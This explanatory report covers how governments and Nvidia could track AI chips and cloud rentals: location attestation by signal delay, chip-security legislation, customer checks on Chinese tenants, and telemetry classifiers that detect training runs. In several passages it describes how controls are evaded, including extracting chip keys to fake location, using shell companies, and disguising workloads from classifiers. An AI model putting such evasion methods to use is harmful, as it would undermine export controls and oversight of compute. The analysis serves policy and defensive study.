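Nvidia gets a steadier flow of information from Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for keeping data centres running smoothly. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator installs a small program on each server and enrols the machine. The program then sends readings of power, temperature, memory bandwidth, network health and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can read the machine's state but cannot change its settings, and Nvidia publishes the source code so customers can check this.

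On newer chips the service also performs attestation, which checks whether a chip is genuine and unmodified. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a key that Nvidia can authenticate. Daily or on demand, a remote Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia's technical description, attestation is available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, its two newest generations. The agent can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but cannot attest those chips.

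Nvidia has explained the location feature less fully. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* relays a Reuters report that the company had built software to estimate a chip's country from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) likewise describes a method that combines server telemetry with communication delay.

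Nvidia is making the software compulsory for some customers. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are companies, like Megaspeed, that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out. Tom's Hardware had reported earlier, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, a status Megaspeed once held.

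Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about as many as the example cluster contains, but around half a percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

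A smuggler who moves a server from Malaysia to Shenzhen will not run the reporting software there. But if every neocloud has to report, missing reports are a reason to investigate. If 5,000 chips in Malaysia stopped reporting on the same weekend, Nvidia could ask to see them, since it plans to continue its site visits. The cause might still be a power failure, a network fault or a move to another building.

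Compulsory reporting could have helped in the Megaspeed case, since most of the missing GPUs were probably Blackwells, which support attestation. With the software in place, Nvidia could have listed the serial numbers of GPUs that had never enrolled or had stopped reporting, instead of comparing customs entries with a count of racks.

### Measuring distance by delay

An operator can type any address into a monitoring system, so a good location check should not depend on the operator's word. Delay-based location uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works as follows:

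1. The verifier, such as Nvidia or a government, sets up a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. Suppose it is in Singapore.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret value stored in its hardware, and sends back the signature.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key, which the maker has on file.
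5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, then

10 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. The chip, or at least whatever holds its key, is therefore no more than 1,000 km from the landmark. The random number stops the owner from recording an answer in advance, and the signature stops a different machine from answering. Engineers point out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that a ping proves little without a signature. Companies already use pings to check which country their data is stored in.

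The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum calculated from the reply time, because cables take detours, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum. These delays can make a chip in its permitted location fail the test, but they cannot make a distant chip pass. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply over fibre in less than 38 milliseconds. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", the researcher Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

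Owners can also add delay on purpose. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines this tactic in detail. The tactic matters most for systems that estimate a position from several delays, since a false delay can shift the estimate.

The reply time needed to rule out mainland China depends on how far the landmark is from it. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply within 10 milliseconds is enough for a landmark there. This holds even if the owner uses a radio link, which is faster than fibre and would let a reply arrive in that time from up to 1,500 km away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond. An online post, *AI compute governance*, makes similar calculations for places near China and finds that a distance of 500 km allows 5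 milliseconds over fibre but only 3.3 in a vacuum.

Voltgrid News cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres, or a site in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that found good accuracy worldwide would require fewer than 500 landmarks. It also argues that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, because the chips already have the communication hardware. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, so the method could work on the older generation even though Nvidia's attestation service does not cover it.

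All of this depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracts the key can copy it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will answer the landmark's challenges promptly and with valid signatures while the chip itself works in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the key the main security issue, and a government hiding a training run could study the chips in its own laboratories for as long as it liked. If every chip has a different key, the operator of the example cluster would have to extract 100,000 of them. That would be slow if each extraction meant taking a chip apart, but quick if a software flaw exposed the keys.

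In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. The method would also have to withstand an opponent who tries to imitate a GPU's fingerprint on another machine.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would legally require location checks. Under the bill as drafted, chips could be tracked through facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A seller might therefore comply without getting any signal from a chip.

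Earlier drafts were more specific. The July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed certification only by US-headquartered companies that keep continuous control of the chips. The text considered in August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department a year to require location verification before any covered chip was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It also called for technology that was feasible on the day the law took effect.

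The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By July, congressional sources expected the Senate to add the act to the annual defence bill, according to a newsletter item reposted by the Office of Senator Banks (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

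On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects are good, but as of 4 December it was not yet law. For now, the requirement to run location software comes from Nvidia's own terms of business. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access works through licences and customer checks.

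### Back doors, lost sales and old chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence with the summons, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, since it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. But the episode shows that even a proposal for tracking can make foreign buyers suspicious.

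Days later Nvidia argued publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Supporters of the Act reply that it requires neither. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area.

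That reply addresses remote control better than remote access. Any channel out of a data centre is a possible way in, and a flaw in a monitoring agent could give an attacker access to servers that hold very valuable models. A competitor who saw the readings could also tell how busy a site is. A bare location check is less exposed because it only has to receive a random number and return a signature. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects far more, so the security objection applies more to it than to the simplest system the Act would allow.

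Nvidia's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has also called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia has built. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

Industry groups also worry that a tracking mandate would hurt sales. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which several companies argue that it would help sales. Some of these companies make location technology and would profit from a mandate. The bill's supporters expect tracking to let American firms sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without fear that the chips will move on to China. One server seller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new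 US rules were "another hurdle", but that it would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval.

The chips already in use pose a harder problem. A firmware update helps only if the owner installs it, and someone running smuggled H100s has a strong reason not to. A rule that applies at export would miss hardware that left the United States years ago, unless the owner later resold or moved it lawfully. Smuggled chips already in China will probably never respond to a landmark server, and the system does not cover Huawei's chips. Baker and colleagues warn that verification through on-chip features may require replacing insecure chips. A government could demand this under a treaty, but it could hardly make a smuggler comply.

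### Where a chip is and what it computes

Suppose the example cluster sits in a Malaysian data centre and each of its 100,000 chips passes a daily location check. The verifier would know that one small area held enough computing power for a large training run, which sales records often cannot show. The verifier would still not know whether the chips were training a model, answering users' questions or standing idle, or whether the tenant was a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI lab. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat finding the chips and checking that nobody is using them for a large run as separate goals.

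Power and network readings from Fleet Intelligence could give some indication of the type of work, but they do not show who the customer is, so Nvidia has to get that information from the cloud provider. It now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) summarises in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

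## How cloud providers identify who is renting computing power

The customer lists that Nvidia now requests are limited by what the neoclouds know about their tenants. Neoclouds often know very little about small accounts, since an email address and a credit card are enough to rent a few chips by the hour. A tenant who wants thousands of chips for months has to negotiate a contract, which gives the provider much more information.

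### What the provider has on file

The example run would take 216 million chip-hours (100,000 chips for 90 days). At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $432 million. Before committing that much hardware, a provider will normally want registration papers, proof that the customer can pay and often a deposit. It also has to know the number and model of chips the customer wants, the type of network and the length of the rental. Once the rental begins, the provider can record which bank accounts the payments come from and which internet addresses the engineers connect from.

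The size of the order is the hardest of these to fake. Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024) includes an analysis by Tim Fist of CNAS, who points out that billing data alone can reveal a lot. For example, a customer with 20,000 H100s on a high-speed network is probably not hosting a small website. The customer might still be serving a finished model to users instead of training one, and the provider would need telemetry to tell the difference.

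A tenant's identity is easier to fake. A KYC check starts with the company that signs the contract and works up through its shareholders to the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the tenant. At each level the provider depends on documents from a company registry, and some offshore registries do not disclose owners. The provider can also check payments and logins. If a Malaysian company with three employees pays from a Hong Kong account and its engineers log in from Beijing, the provider has good reason to ask about a parent company. But the tenant can open a local bank account and hide its engineers' internet addresses with a virtual private network. Fist notes that anyone with enough money for a frontier training run can also afford fake identification and shell companies.

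Some data-centre owners know less than cloud providers about who is using the computers, because they don't own them. In a colocation contract, the owner supplies space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. The owner knows the tenant's name and how much electricity it uses. If the tenant rents the servers to another company, the owner may never learn that company's name.

### Resellers and borrowed names

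Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, seems to have been a tenant of this kind. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. If YTL supplied only the building and the power, its contract would have been with Speedmatrix, and only Speedmatrix would have had a contract with Alibaba. Malaysia's government is preparing an advisory for data-centre operators about companies the US has blacklisted.

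A subsidiary can hide the user just as well as a reseller can, sometimes with the provider's help. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. They had divided the drives this way to avoid attracting the attention of Malaysian customs. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers trained a model there and took its parameters home.

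The company first rented the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore began examining the chip trade more closely, the data centre asked the company to sign through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore company as its parent. Anyone who later checked the contract against the company registry would have found a local firm with local directors. The data centre knew that this firm was acting for the original customer, because it had suggested the change.

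Carrying the data by hand also avoided a large transfer from China over the data centre's network, which would have left a trace. But it left other traces, because four foreign visitors arrived with passports and a pile of drives to connect. A provider that wanted to know who its tenant was could have found out by checking the visitors when they arrived.

### Which of these rentals were lawful

As reported, the Malaysian rental was lawful under the US rules of the time, despite the precautions at customs. Before November 2026, the main restriction on such rentals concerned weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew a Chinese customer would train models for those purposes.

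*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Noah Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes several larger rentals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years.

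| User | What it reportedly rented | Size relative to the example cluster | US legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the hard drives | About 300 servers in Malaysia | About 2%, if each held eight H100s | Lawful |
| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia | About 6% | Lawful |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider | About 38% | Lawful |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Nvidia chips in South-East Asia | Unknown | Lawful as rentals |
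| Alibaba, through Speedmatrix | Nvidia chips in Johor | Unknown | Renting was lawful; how Megaspeed obtained and handled its chips is under investigation |

The table counts each Blackwell as two and a half H100s. At that rate, INF Tech would need more than four years for the example run, and Tencent about eight months. Tan cites INF Tech's small scale as a reason to doubt that remote access matters much, but that argument does not apply to Tencent, which could finish the run within the economically sensible limit of about nine months.

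These companies had reason to be discreet because they wanted to protect trade secrets, faced Chinese pressure to buy domestic chips, and feared that Washington would change the law.

### The 2024 proposal to report foreign training runs

The US government came close to requiring cloud companies to report such runs. On 29 January 2024 BIS proposed a rule for US providers of rented computing, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. It had three main parts:

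1. Each provider would run a customer identification programme, with procedures for verifying identities and keeping records, and report on it to the Commerce Department.
2. Each provider would make sure that foreign resellers of its services did the same.
3. Each provider would report to Commerce within 15 days when it knew of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potentially dangerous capabilities. The report would cover the customer, the amount of computing, the expected start and end dates, and the security of the model's parameters.

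Commerce could also have told providers to cut off a particular customer, or a whole country, over malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, and the restriction would have lapsed after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

The proposal did not set a computing threshold of its own. Its definition of a reportable model mentioned "at least tens of billions of parameters", which Fist found oddly vague. Providers therefore looked to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre, with fast internal links and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. That is the nominal speed of 100,000 H100s, so the example run would have just qualified, but not if it had been split between two sites of 50,000 chips each.

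Fist also said that a French AI lab might not want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, to report what kind of model it was training. He suggested that secure hardware might one day confirm facts about a computation without exposing the code or data.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. This ended the mandate for reports on training runs. The customer identification part of the rule rested on a separate order from January 2021, which Trump had signed in his first term and did not revoke. But in May 2026 Tan still described the cloud as a "largely unregulated channel".

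Even if Commerce had finalised the rule, it would have missed most of the rentals in the table, because its duties applied only to US providers and their resellers. They did not cover Malaysian or Japanese companies that bought their own Nvidia chips and rented them out.

### Two routes and the Remote Access Security Act

Tan distinguishes two legal gaps. A Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in a third country, as in all the cases above, or from one inside the United States. The difference matters for detection because different companies see the tenants in each case. BIS could already limit rentals in third countries by attaching conditions to chip exports. It had little power over rentals inside the United States, because selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably use American data centres too but prefer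 third countries, where Washington is less able to collect intelligence.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government close both gaps by extending export controls to remote access, which Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* summarises as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. BIS would have to write regulations before any rental was banned. Those regulations could require providers to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed. Violators in the United States or abroad could face civil and criminal penalties.

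An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) announced a new Senate version in December 2025. The House passed its own version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Lobby lists Senate passage as pending, and Congress Docket dates the last action to 13 January.

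A second bill would require less of providers. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The November 2026 rule has since closed much of the third-country route without new legislation. All three rentals of known size in the table exceed the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s, and Tencent's is almost fifty times the threshold.

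The rule also addresses some of the simpler ways around a threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that it adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work and data as one system. It also applies when the owner of chips already abroad switches them from a permitted customer to a Chinese one, even if that owner had no part in the original export. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of many unconnected providers, but would need more than 140 such contracts to match the example cluster, and the sites would be hard to use together for a single run.

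The licence requirement depends on what the company shipping or transferring the chips knows. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and allow officials to infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A data centre would have trouble claiming ignorance if it suggested a new corporate identity to its Chinese tenant, but would have a much better defence if the tenant deceived it with good forgeries.

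Because the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, it appears to leave Chinese companies free to use data centres in the US. Wiley Rein also reads it as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without fully overturning it. Tan had warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones.

### Whether to close the routes

Supporters of controls argue that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip but let a customer use the same chip over the internet, since remote access is good enough for training frontier models and analysing intelligence. Mike Lawler, the sponsor of the House bill, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in export controls. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as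 a step that would help protect America's lead. Supporters also expect Chinese developers with less American computing power to take longer to catch up with American ones, and they want to use cloud access as leverage in trade talks.

Opponents reply that Washington can use the threat only once. After a ban, China has more reason to build its own chips and less to lose. It can also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and it makes 93% of the world's supply of the kind of magnets American defence companies need. Governments in South-East Asia dislike American rules for buildings on their soil. Data-centre owners there may prefer Chinese chips, which involve less paperwork, though Tan notes that China has few to spare for export at present.

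Renting computing power to Chinese labs arguably gives the US government a view of Chinese AI development. Cloud providers are technically able to monitor what their customers run, but they generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. If a Chinese lab moves its work from a rented cluster to one in China, agencies can no longer use that law to collect information about it.

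This argument supports allowing rentals in American data centres more than it supports allowing them everywhere. The providers in the reported cases were Malaysian, Indonesian and Japanese, and US agencies cannot demand their records as readily as those of American providers. The agencies may learn more than before about Chinese customers if the November rule drives some of them into American data centres, but will learn less if the customers move their training to China instead, as SemiAnalysis expects.

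Enforcement is a weaker point because BIS is already stretched by checking hardware exports, according to findings by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, that Tan cites. BIS must now also administer a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, according to its announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such an arrangement before. In practice, the providers will do most of the vetting.

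### Which providers Washington could ask

A government can put legal pressure on its own companies even when their data centres are abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far this would extend America's reach. The researchers searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries during 2024, putting one standard question to an AI search tool and searching manually where it found nothing clear. They reviewed every entry by hand and listed 775 existing and planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States.

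The study counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Since few projects disclose how many chips they have, the study used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US operator | 18% | 48% | 56% |
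| Chinese operator | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value (48%), because their projects are larger. The study uses an outside estimate that about 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is inside the United States. If US companies also run 48% of the remaining capacity, American authorities may have legal power over about 76% of the total.

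The US share of investment outside the country could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the unidentified operators is American, to 84%, if all of them are. Richardson and colleagues also warn that some governments deliberately under-report their computing projects and that data on China are especially poor, which would make the American share look too large. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom, and some of the planned projects may never open.

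Operators of the same nationality can also differ in how much they know about their customers. The study's default list of US operators includes Equinix, best known for colocation, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which own the servers they rent out. A legal order to a colocation company may produce a tenant's name and a power bill, while an order to a cloud company can produce records of chip-hours, payments and logins.

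The 48% figure is probably too optimistic for hidden runs. A customer with something to hide can choose its provider, and none of the reported providers above was American. Such a customer has most reason to avoid American companies, which Washington could question most easily. To get information from foreign providers, Washington needs the host government's help or the leverage that comes from supplying the chips. That leverage is broad, because every AI project in the study with information about its GPUs used American designs.

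### What bank reporting suggests

Banks have decades of experience with the duty that the 2024 proposal would have given cloud providers. American financial institutions must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when they suspect that a transaction involves a crime. They filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023, according to FinCEN.

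Investigators follow up on few of the suspicious activity reports that banks file. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, 19 banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of these reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. For the reports that banks must file automatically on large cash transactions, the average was 0.44%.

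The Institute's members would like lighter duties, and the figures leave out some uses. Investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and an old report can become useful years later when a name turns up in another case. The Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72% said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Still, a bank risks a penalty for missing a suspicious transaction and almost none for reporting an innocent one, so it files a report when in doubt.

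Cloud providers would face the same incentive but have far fewer large customers. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could form at most about 200 clusters of 100,000 chips, or about 27,000 clusters of 760 chips, roughly the H100 equivalent of the November threshold. There would be far fewer tenants than that, since many owners use their chips themselves. Epoch AI expects only about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, so a small office could read every report at that threshold. A lower threshold would catch smaller runs and split runs, but it would also produce more reports on ordinary businesses.

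A duty to report every large foreign run is also less vulnerable to false identities than a rule about Chinese ownership. If a US provider had rented a cluster above the reporting threshold to the company in Kuala Lumpur and believed its papers, it would still have reported a large training run by a foreign customer under the 2024 proposal, though it would have named the wrong owner. A provider abroad that believed the same papers would conclude that the customer was not Chinese and that the November rule did not require a licence.

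## How a cloud provider can recognise a training run

A tenant can give its cloud provider a false name, but it still has to run the training on the provider's machines. Without opening the tenant's files, the provider can measure how much power those machines draw and how much data they exchange. It then has to use the pattern of these readings to tell training from inference.

### Why training looks different from answering queries

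To answer a query, a model needs only a forward pass, in which data move through its layers from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimiser then uses the results to adjust the parameters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a piece of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. A provider does not know how much text the tenant is processing, so it cannot apply this ratio directly. It can learn more from how the power draw changes over time.

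In a large run, thousands of chips each process a share of a batch, then combine their results before any chip starts the next batch. The chips draw more power while computing than while exchanging results. Computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers cycles of one to ten seconds and estimates that the power draw of 100,000 H100s, the number in the example cluster, would swing by about 67 MW if they dropped to idle power between steps. That swing is nearly half of the site's 140 MW and would recur every few seconds for three months.

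Inference is less regular because users send requests of different lengths at different times, and the serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. Power still fluctuates, but without a fixed rhythm, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* explains. The lack of a strong rhythm does not prove that a cluster is doing inference, however, because engineers may smooth a training run's power swings simply to protect electrical equipment. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth them, notes that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second.

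Network traffic also has a recognisable pattern, because the chips in a training job exchange data with the same partners at the same point in every step. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that uses this pattern on a large commercial training platform. Researchers from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built it to find faults in jobs whose setup tenants do not disclose to the platform. It uses records from the network switches, which list the sender, receiver, time and size of each transfer but not its contents. It groups the machines that communicate with each other, then finds the bursts of traffic that end each training step.

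The system used one minute of records to identify 19 separate jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the tenants. In a test on 1,024 GPUs, its timeline of the training steps was within 0.3% of the job's own logs. The platform exists for training, so the system did not have to distinguish training from inference. But a provider can use it to work out how many chips a job uses and how fast its steps run, without the tenant's help.

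### From readings to a probability

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a provider can roughly classify a job from its billing records, which show the number and type of chips and the length of the rental. Rahman and Tajdari classify jobs more finely using nine readings that Nvidia's chips already produce: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the rates at which data enter and leave the chip through its connection to the server. Software collects these readings once a second without measurably slowing the customer's job.

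The software divides the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 statistics for each. These include the average power, how much it varies, whether memory use is rising and how closely the power readings repeat after a few seconds. None of them contains the tenant's code, data or model parameters.

The statistics go to a random forest, a standard classification method that here combines 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. An algorithm builds the trees from labelled examples. For a new window, each tree estimates the probability of training, and the classifier reports the average.

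The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for practical use first separates AI from other computing, then separates training from inference. The second stage uses only the shape of the readings over time, not their absolute levels. Otherwise the classifier might learn that 600 watts means training, which might not hold for other chips.

Simpler tests, such as checking the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, do not work well. Rahman and Tajdari also tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio within the range typical of training.

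The classifier's user also has to choose the probability at which it raises an alarm. An inspector looking for secret training would set a low threshold and accept more false alarms. A cloud provider would probably set a higher one, because each false alarm flags a paying customer.

### How accurate the classifier was

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Training accounted for 867 of the runs and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle machines. They tested their classifier only on runs they had not used to build it.

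The classifier labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows of other work (its false-positive rate). Its accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

These rates are for single windows. A 90-day run contains about 260,000 windows per chip, so averaging the results could remove most of the random error. Averaging would not help with an inference service that consistently resembles training, because the classifier would probably make the same mistake in every window. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common training is among the provider's jobs.

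The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar hardware when the researchers built it with data from only one type of GPU. Classifiers built with data from consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. When the researchers used data from eight types and tested on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% every time. A provider with data from a good range of older Nvidia chips could therefore probably use such a classifier on a new one. The experiment did not include chips from Huawei, Google or Amazon.

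Deliberate disguise lowers accuracy, to between 43% and 87% for the hardest kinds when the classifier has not seen them before.

A bigger concern is that the test was small. No job used more than eight GPUs, all in one server, and the whole experiment used about 117 GPU-hours. The example cluster would use that many in about four seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a real Meta cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs that uses 150 MW.

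Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain easy to recognise because they involve so much communication between chips. Their results give this some support, since the classifier caught at least 99.6% of training on several GPUs, a higher share than on single GPUs. But they did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, the most likely workload for a large cluster that is not training.

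Another gap is reinforcement learning, now a large part of how AI companies train their models. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the parameters. Generating the answers is inference, so much of the job should look like inference even when the developer isn't hiding anything. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training jobs, so their results are more relevant to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

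### What a positive result leaves open

If the classifier gives a job a 98% probability of training, the tenant is almost certainly training something, but it could be a hospital adapting a small model to its own records. To find out whether the run is large, the provider also needs the number of chips and the length of the job. The Chinese company whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia rented perhaps 2,400 chips. If these were H100s, two months of training at 40% utilisation would have taken about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, one sixtieth of the example run.

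Whether a training run is forbidden depends on the customer and the law. The US rule of November 2026 does not require anyone to recognise training, because a Chinese tenant with 5,000 H100s would exceed its threshold even if it used them only to answer its customers' queries. Distinguishing training from inference matters more for rules about training itself, such as the abandoned 2024 reporting proposal or a treaty that limits training but allows inference.

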